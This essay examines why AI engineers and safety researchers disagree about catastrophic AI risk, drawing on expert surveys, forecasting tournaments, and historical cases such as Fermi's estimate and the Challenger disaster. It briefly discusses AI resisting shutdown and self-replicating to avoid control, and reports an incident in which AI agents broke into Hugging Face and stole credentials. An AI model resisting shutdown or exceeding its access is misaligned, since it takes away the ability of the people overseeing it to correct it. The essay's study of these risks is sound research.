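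Steinhardt started mostly on the engineering side but came to think that engineers overlook something in their own evidence. Machine learning systems have repeatedly changed in kind as they grew. Large language models, for example, became able to pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. Anyone who trusts this record should therefore expect future systems to do things that today's systems don't, including failing in new ways. Measurements of today's systems can't reveal all of these changes, and some failures might appear too quickly for people to wait and see, so engineers have reason to take thought experiments seriously.

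Steinhardt thought the philosophers underrated how far experimental findings carry over to later systems. In 2013, researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misidentify it. Networks had changed a great deal by 2022, but as far as Steinhardt knew, they all still had this weakness, and the best partial remedy was the same for all of them. Steinhardt also cited biologists whose discoveries from studying viruses that infect bacteria turned out to hold for humans. One reader objected that those biologists already knew a lot about humans, whereas aliens who had seen only bacteria might have concluded that the intelligent animals on Earth reproduce by splitting in two.

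In the comments on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the next post in the series, another reader complained that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from engineering, and asked whether philosophy had ever predicted anything better. Steinhardt answered that neither approach was superior. Machine learning researchers relied on something like 95% empirical evidence and 5% philosophy, and Steinhardt recommended a mixture closer to half and half. The reader's challenge is fair, because the coffee argument gave a reason to expect that machines would resist control but no way to predict which machines would do so, or when.

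Steinhardt later gave rough weights to different guides to the future of AI in *Anchor Weights for ML*: 4 for current machine learning systems, 3 for complex systems, 2 for thought experiments, 0.3 for humans, 0.2 for corporations and 0.1 for non-human animals. These are one researcher's judgements, but they are a useful check on the 2019 debate. By his weights, LeCun and Russell spent much of the thread on some of the weakest evidence available. LeCun reasoned from children, laws and orangutans, and Russell from fossil fuel companies that had set out to maximise profit and endangered the climate.

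### Fermi's ten per cent

People who agree on how likely something is can still disagree about what caution requires. Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, two physicists at Columbia University, had that disagreement in early 1939. Szilard had just learned that uranium atoms split when they absorb a neutron, a particle from the atomic nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, the splitting could continue as a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the idea from the Germans, and he asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to talk to Fermi about it.

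According to Szilard's memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Rabi pressed him, and Fermi said that remote meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia.

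Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would happen and taking "all the necessary precautions". Nobody in the room challenged the 10% chance. Fermi was applying a scientist's rule about what to announce, while Szilard was applying a rule about what to prepare for.

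Szilard then borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium, and looked for the neutrons with Walter Zinn on 3 March. They found some in one afternoon. Fermi's own experiment gave the same result after he borrowed Szilard's neutron source. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, puts the result at about two neutrons released for each one absorbed. Szilard and Edward Teller still wanted to keep the finding secret. Fermi wanted to publish, but went along with the majority until a French team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie published first. He then saw no point in waiting, and Columbia published too.

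The story is popular with people who warn about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells it, including Rabi's reply. It illustrates well why "unlikely" is not a reason to do nothing. It is weaker as evidence about AI, since people remember Fermi's 10% chance because it came true. If physicists had raised ten such alarms, each with a 10% chance of being right, we would expect about nine to have been wrong, and few people would now tell stories about those nine. Szilard himself wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938, only weeks before Fermi's estimate, to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he could not make it work.

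Once Szilard and Fermi had the equipment, they could also test the doubtful step in an afternoon without endangering anyone. AI researchers can test whether a current model resists being switched off, but they can't safely build a superintelligence to see whether the result still holds.

### Who has to prove what?

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023) that AI researchers often make the wrong kind of conservative assumption. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 example of planning a toll bridge. A conservative revenue forecast assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge. A conservative strength calculation assumes that ten times as many will, and that most of them will be driving fifteen-ton trucks. Bensinger thought researchers were making the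 first kind of assumption about AI, as an accountant would, when they should have been making the second, as an engineer would.

Some readers defended the researchers. One pointed out that engineers have a great deal of data on traffic, and that even without it they know what a truck weighs and can calculate the load of a bridge packed with trucks from end to end. Nobody, this reader argued, can do that for an AI system that doesn't exist yet and whose design is unknown. Another thought that preparing for an AI that invents nanotechnology was like designing a bridge in case it made the traffic go a million times faster. In that reader's view, a careful forecaster would start from the facts that no existential catastrophe has ever happened and that new technologies tend to level off, and would estimate the risk at far below 10%.

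Bensinger replied that the post's point was that people who gave a danger one chance in ten should behave as if they meant it, not that anyone should guard against one-in-a-thousand dangers. That is a sound answer to someone like Fermi, who had a number and could defend it. But as a reader on another forum argued, many AI researchers may not hold any such belief. They give a number in surveys, but they really think long abstract arguments reveal very little about what will happen. The experiment with the "1 in X" format somewhat supports this view.

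This is the best defence of the stricter standard, but it also means that someone who distrusts abstract arguments about AI has no grounds for calling the risk either high or low. LeCun's claim that a specialised machine would always defeat a superintelligent one was as abstract as Russell's robot example, and nobody had tested it.

A strict standard is easier to apply to one claim at a time. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) examined a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argued that it depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders had not supported well enough. AI has since advanced faster than most experts expected, which makes fast growth easier to believe. But companies can also produce fast growth by buying more chips every year, so rapid progress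 alone does not show that AI is improving itself as the hypothesis describes.

Safety researchers sometimes put the burden of proof on sceptics. *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* puts it on anyone who denies that artificial general intelligence can ever be built, because engineers could in principle simulate a human brain. That seems fair for a claim about what could ever be possible. The claim that such a machine would be dangerous is separate and needs its own evidence, so it would be unfair to put the same burden on someone who doubts it.

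In another reply to Bensinger, a reader explained why the same person might reasonably follow both rules. A forecaster whose words affect only their own reputation does best to sound measured. If a catastrophe comes, nobody will be left to give them credit, and if it doesn't, they will look foolish. The calculation changes if a warning can make a difference. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, that sounding the alarm raises the chance of a serious response by half a percentage point, and that such a response would give humanity a 20% chance of survival. The alarm then adds 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.01%, to humanity's chance of survival. For eight billion people, that is 800,000 expected lives saved. The figures were invented, and the reader added that a false alarm could draw money away from other dangers or make people ignore a later warning.

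Not all engineers work to the standard that LeCun had in mind. One commenter on *More Is Different for AI* complained that even people who study AI risk treat every safety problem as a topic for machine learning research, which is only a narrow part of engineering. In fields where failures kill people, the builder has the burden of proof. According to *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, engineers in these fields need models that explain how a system functions, from the tolerances of each part to the performance of the whole, and that firmly predict it will work. They then compare masses of test data with the models to find what they have overlooked. By this standard, a lack of data about future AI systems would be a reason not to switch them on.

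Nobody could have met that standard for the first aeroplanes. LeCun reminded Russell that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and that engineers learned from the accidents. Aircraft engineers could learn that way because a crash killed, at worst, the people on board and some people on the ground. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on how bad the first serious accident would be.

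## Do doubters change their minds when they learn the arguments?

Safety researchers often think that doubters haven't read the arguments, which is a simpler explanation than different standards of argument. If that were the main reason for doubt, people who know the arguments would worry more than people who don't, and teaching the arguments to doubters would make them worry too. Surveys do find that people who know the arguments worry more, but teaching the arguments to doubters has had much less effect than this explanation suggests.

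### What AI experts know about the case

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts which AI safety ideas they knew and what they thought of the danger. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and roughly one in ten replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

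Many of them did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Fifty-eight per cent had at most heard of scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem itself.

Field also had respondents rate their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

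| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
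| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

The first statement is the direct question that the large surveys lacked, and 43% of respondents agreed with it. Yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. They could consistently hold both views if they thought the danger was real but the best-known warnings went too far.

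Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that AIs would be tools without goals and that we could always turn them off. People with this outlook, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", generally wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer safety terms. In the other outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", advanced systems develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one person named the belief that AIs could be turned off if they behaved badly, and another named the belief that AI would eventually act in a way that destroyed humans.

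The clusters are correlations, and plenty of people mixed the two outlooks. The three professions hardly differed on whether self-preservation drives would emerge, but they differed far more on whether people could turn the machines off. Many academics seem to accept something close to the conclusion of instrumental convergence while still trusting people to turn the machines off, so learning the term would not give them a new reason to worry.

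Not knowing a term is also weak evidence of not knowing the idea. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Most people who have trained a model have done this, even if they don't know the term.

The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with the machine learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which model the dependencies among many variables. It would be hasty for a builder to conclude from this that safety researchers worry because they know too little machine learning, and equally hasty to attribute all doubt to unfamiliarity with the safety literature.

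The figures for safety researchers also come from very few people. They made up nine per cent of the 111 respondents, or ten people, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The averages suggest that even fewer answered these questions, since an average of 1.57 is possible with seven whole-number scores (11 ÷ 7) but not with ten. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is so large that it probably isn't due to chance, but its exact size is unreliable.

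### Does knowledge cause worry, or worry cause knowledge?

The more familiar respondents were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The pattern was clearer for scalable oversight, where 15% of respondents who knew the term thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

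But worried people may read more about AI's dangers, which would produce the same pattern even if the reading never persuaded anyone. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers are worried, and 60% of the worried ones read the safety literature but only 20% of the others do. That makes 12 worried readers and 16 unworried ones, so 43% of the readers are worried. Among the 72 who don't read it, 8 are worried, or 11%. In a survey, readers would be almost four times as likely to be worried, although nobody had changed their mind. Safety researchers add to the pattern, because they learn the terms at work.

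An experiment can separate the two explanations, and Field ran a small one. A computer randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. The first was an essay by Russell, and the second was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several technologies. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts very rapid progress. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents then rated the statements again.

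Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The texts had similar effects, though respondents found Russell's the most convincing. Field takes the small shifts as a sign that the two outlooks are resistant to change and that people may be defensive about them.

The experiment was too weak to show that. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text. Answers to the question about overstated risks typically varied by 1.2 points, so in a simple comparison of scores afterwards, two groups would have had to differ by about 0.7 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. An effect large enough to close a third of the gap between academics and safety researchers could easily have gone undetected.

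### An hour of conversation

A conversation gives doubters more time to consider the arguments and a chance to object. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to two major machine learning conferences. Gates presented the arguments about misalignment and instrumental convergence and asked the researchers what they thought of each.

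Fifty-five of the 97 accepted the argument about misalignment at some point in the conversation, and 30 of them had never heard of AI alignment. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, found that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the arguments. Belief that AGI would ever arrive mattered more and was close to a precondition for concern. That belief was not always fixed. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date for it in the same conversation.

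Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more often sympathetic to the arguments, and researchers who rejected them had been cited less on average. So the worried researchers were not, as a group, the least knowledgeable about AI. Gates found no big difference between researchers in academia and those in industry.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 answered. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work. This is the best evidence that explaining the arguments can make a difference, but it is limited. There was no comparison group, and Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved, so someone who found the case weaker than expected could also have answered yes.

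During the interviews, Gates also asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said they had. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. If none of the 39 people not asked had changed their minds, the share would be 25%. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, so they probably weren't just being polite.

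### Which texts researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns then tested whether some texts worked better than others. For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, published in December 2022, they gave 28 randomly chosen authors from machine learning conferences a set of introductions to AI safety. The participants rated how much they liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

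They liked Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* best, then a talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman. Pieces by Russell and by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, came next. They tended not to like essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which are popular among effective altruists. They complained that some texts were philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears and existential risk, and offered too little empirical evidence. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers.

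Researchers may have liked Steinhardt's series because they had to accept so little, not because of how it was presented. One reader of the results pointed out that the series never explicitly says that AI might cause an existential catastrophe and barely mentions alignment. If so, the researchers were objecting to the conclusion itself and not to how other authors presented it. Several readers noted that the survey should have asked how far each text changed people's minds. Another suggested swapping the authors' names, since people may dismiss a stranger's argument as speculation when they would consider it insightful from a respected colleague.

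Kaj, another reader, thought an uncontroversial text might still help by getting researchers to think about the subject and perhaps reach the stronger arguments themselves. Someone else found this alarming, because safety researchers who choose arguments for their persuasiveness could win converts even when the researchers are wrong.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it about 2%. Participants worked together and were paid to persuade each other, but the two groups' estimates did not move much closer. Alexander suggested that many participants had barely seen the arguments before and needed more time.

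So in April and May 2023 the institute gave a smaller group more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

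The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had to do some reading first, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of them also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view. Everyone estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

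| Group | Median before (range) | Median after (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% (0.0000001–3%) | 0.12% (0.0001–2%) |
| Concerned | 25% (4–65%) | 20% (2.4–55%) |

The sceptics' estimates hardly changed. Their median rose slightly, while their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to respond to the danger after GPT-4 came out. Only one cited a better understanding of the evidence, specifically of how often other species had died out after humans arose.

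Each side seems to have understood the other's arguments, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they disagreed. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for concern was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the other side stressed rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the incentives for companies to be careless. One sceptic even matched the other side's tone, complaining on its behalf about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

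People can summarise an argument without feeling its force, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer. But safety researchers cannot say that these 11 people haven't engaged with the case. The study's main weakness is that few of the sceptics built AI, so the result shows that informed people can go on doubting, but not why engineers do.

### What divided them

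Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants reasoned that a more intelligent species often wipes out less intelligent ones when it arrives, as humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

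The difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains only a little of the gap. When the institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their minds. The concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

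Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later. If a sceptic at 0.1% thinks there is a 10% chance of moving to 1%, that possibility alone accounts for the whole 0.1% (0.10 × 1%). Anyone that confident must expect most discoveries to change their estimate very little. Another reason is that the two groups were looking for different evidence. The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power harmfully. A very informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

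The two sides came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and AI making human life miserable. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Because the question also covered more kinds of disaster, the longer period explains only part of the agreement. But timing clearly mattered, since the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

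Many of the sceptics did not find their own low estimates reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Giving a low estimate did not make these people opponents of safety work.

### Have events done more than arguments?

Since 2025 the institute has run a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track what these groups expect from AI and why. The panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists.

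In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups halved in nine months. The panelists answered a survey rather than debating each other, so the superforecasters most likely adjusted because they saw what AI could do.

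That is a larger change in views than eight weeks of argument produced, but it concerned how important AI is, not how dangerous. About three-quarters of participants also stayed within a point of their first answer.

Estimates of catastrophe on the same panel remain low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports expert estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance that, by 2100, AI will have caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If progress is rapid, the median estimate is 10%.

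The superforecasters were, if anything, more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. So the forecasters who doubted in 2023 that AI would cause extinction belong to a group that expects it to do serious harm.

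The panel gave these answers by 10 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. That incident resembles part of what the sceptics said in 2023 would change their minds, although stealing credentials is different from surviving an attempt at shutdown.

Past accuracy does not yet show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well overall. Those questions also covered other threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war. On AI alone, Todd found that superforecasters have recently expected progress to come later than it did, which is a reason to give their long timescales less weight.

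### Doubters who already knew the case

Effective altruists are especially useful to ask because their movement treats AI as one of the world's most important problems, so members who doubt this have usually heard the arguments, often from friends. Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, interviewed 22 members who thought that AI could not plausibly cause extinction without malicious people behind it, or that the movement overrated the problem. Of these, 40% had spent at least 100 hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and 10% had spent less than ten hours. Nearly half worked with AI in at least part of their job.

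Their reasons varied. One thought that current AI lacked some essential ingredient of intelligence, so success with statistical learning did not bring general intelligence any closer. Another argued that humans are powerful because millions of them cooperate, and that a single machine, however clever, would face a whole civilisation. A third thought that the world, like the weather, could not be predicted far ahead, and that this limited what intelligence could achieve. Others pointed to the electricity and microchips an AI would need, or to the powerful organisations that would resist it as soon as they suspected its plans.

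Developments since 2022 have weakened some of these arguments. One person could not see why anyone would give an AI access to its own code, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Another expected that a human would always examine an AI's solution before carrying it out, but companies now sell agents that act on their own. The argument about resistance from powerful organisations has held up better because it does not depend on the limits of 2022's technology.

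The interviews show that people can study the case for a hundred hours and still doubt it, but not how many well-read people do, since Trötzmüller looked only for doubters. Trötzmüller thought that some of the doubters' arguments were well reasoned and that others had convincing rebuttals the doubters had never come across, so more reading might have changed a few of their minds. Trötzmüller had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and began the interviews believing that the risk this century was substantial. After 22 conversations with people who disagreed, that belief had not meaningfully changed.

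## Do pay, career and closeness to the work bend judgements of risk?

People can study the case for AI danger for a hundred hours and still doubt it. Critics of the AI companies suspect that builders doubt the danger because they make their living from AI. This suspicion combines four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

An engineer who owns shares in the AI company they work for may say that the warnings are overstated. They may have come to believe this because believing otherwise would be painful or expensive, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Or they may have taken the job only because AI never seemed dangerous to them, which is a selection effect. Other engineers may be worried but keep quiet. Engineers' beliefs may also matter little if the company promotes people who ship products on time and overlooks people who find reasons to wait.

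| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | People worry less after they get the job or the shares, or demand more proof of conclusions that would cost them something |
| Selection | Recruits already differ from other people on their first day, and those who leave differ from those who stay |
| Silence | People give higher estimates anonymously than under their own names, or speak out once they have left |
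| Rewards for shipping | Safety rules loosen as deadlines approach, whatever individual employees believe |

Evidence of these kinds is scarce for AI. Researchers have looked harder at older industries, including the one that makes chemicals.

### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists study whether chemicals harm people, and often have to infer the answer from tests on animals. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology that they published in 1992. Toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did. The researchers called this an affiliation bias.

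The difference was clearest on whether evidence from a study that a chemical causes cancer in animals lets us be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues asked Canadian toxicologists this question in 1993 for *Intuitive Toxicology II*, and British ones in 1994 for *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996).

| Survey | Respondents | Industry: agreed | Academics: agreed | Government: agreed |
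|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 150 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 312 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

In all three countries the industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree. Their rate of agreement was lower than the academics' by 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Roughly two-thirds of the Canadians and Britons who received the survey did not return it, and the groups were small. Either the Canadian or the British gap alone could be due to chance, but all three gaps would be unlikely to point the same way by chance.

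Industry toxicologists in Britain generally trusted animal tests more than academics did. Among the industry toxicologists, 52% agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of academics. When the question specified that a test had found cancer, agreement fell by 22 points among the industry toxicologists and rose by two among the academics.

We would expect this if people held unwelcome results to a higher standard. But agreement also fell by 15 points among the British government toxicologists, whose employer does not sell chemicals. The distinction also has a respectable scientific basis. Laboratories give animals far larger doses than people normally encounter, and 86% of the British toxicologists thought cancer tests exaggerate the danger to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. An unbiased expert could therefore trust animal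 tests in general and still doubt a finding of cancer.

The British survey also asked about 29 everyday and industrial hazards. Academics were at least 15 points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in medicines, chemical pollution at work, alcohol and sunbathing. The gaps on medicines and workplace pollution look like self-interest on the industry side. But a chemical company has no obvious interest in how dangerous people think sunbathing is, so some of the disagreement probably comes from a general difference in outlook between people who choose industry and people who choose universities.

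One such difference is the share of women, who made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists. Women rated nearly every hazard higher than men did, but this can't account for much of the gap between the two groups. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard serious, their larger share among the academics would produce a gap of only about three points (0.20 × 0.15).

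The groups also differed in experience. Academics spent more time on research, while industry toxicologists did more product testing and knew more about assessing risks to people. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the employer effects were real but that they could not separate the causes. A study that followed toxicologists as they moved between universities and companies could do so.

Neil and colleagues thought the bias was "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". The British survey showed how ambiguous the evidence could be. Toxicologists saw the results of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight of the 312 agreed with the official American panel on all four. If an employer can influence experts who are looking at the same data on tumours in rats, it can probably influence people who are judging how machines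 that don't exist yet will behave.

### MacKenzie's certainty trough

A job also puts people closer to the technology. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect that those who know a technology best will trust it most and that ignorant people will fear it. He had studied how the makers and users of American nuclear missiles came to believe that the missiles could hit their targets.

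*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"*, a 2007 blog post by a reading group, explains a pattern Mackenzie found in judgements of missile accuracy. People who produced the accuracy figures were often unsure of them, because they knew what had gone into them. People who relied on the figures without producing them were more confident. Critics who disliked the missiles saw the most uncertainty. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts high, dips in the middle to form the certainty trough, and rises again.

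Barry Goldwater, who ran for president in 1964, was one of those critics. He supported bombers as the main American deterrent and argued that nobody had tested the missiles rigorously. The objection in the blog post is that the graph explains his doubt by distance, when politics had at least as much to do with it. A general who preferred bombers might know a lot about missiles and still be at the far end of the line. The objection is sound, and it makes the trough less useful for predicting people's views, because we have to know their loyalties before we can place them on the graph.

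Lahsen tested the idea on climate models in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005). She spent time with climate modellers and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists around them. People at several sites built the models, so it was hard to separate those who produced the knowledge from those who only used it. Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the models' shortcomings. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog that often criticises climate science, gives an example. Meteorologists at an American research centre wanted to check the models against the weather and complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality".

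Closeness to the work can improve judgements of risk or bias them. People who build a model know its weak points, but they have also spent years on it and may not welcome outsiders who find more.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates at NASA of the chance of such a loss ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. It eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were about right.

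The managers had data on past failures. The safety officer for the launch range had counted nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

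This looks like the missile case, with the engineers unsure and the managers who relied on them confident, although the engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, put the chance of an engine causing a failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said one or two in 100. The Marshall estimate was more than 30 times that of the Rocketdyne engineers, who were closest to the engines and worked for the company that sold them.

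Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure, without claiming to know which was right. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. Better information could help a manager who believed the low number, but one who privately believed the engineers would need permission to be honest.

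Much of Feynman's report concerns a misjudgement of risk that could happen without any pressure from pay or career. Hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the seals were not designed to erode at all. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which an engineer would call a failed design even though the bridge is still standing.

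NASA loosened its rules for the engines in a similar way. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept appearing in the shuttle's blades, NASA started to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Each change came with a logical-sounding argument and let the next launch go ahead on time. Feynman thought standards usually loosen like this when engineers cannot work fast enough to meet both the schedule and the original rules.

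Feynman found that one part of the shuttle programme, its flight software, was still checked strictly. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would and treated any error as very serious. The programmers had the same employer and launch schedule as the rest of the programme, so such pressure does not always weaken safety checks. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they were expensive and had rarely found anything.

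### Shares and silence

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which can be worth millions of dollars. An engineer's wealth may therefore depend on whether the company keeps building and selling more capable models. That gives the engineer a reason to believe this work is safe, but it also gives engineers who are frightened by the work a reason to stay even if they still think it is dangerous.

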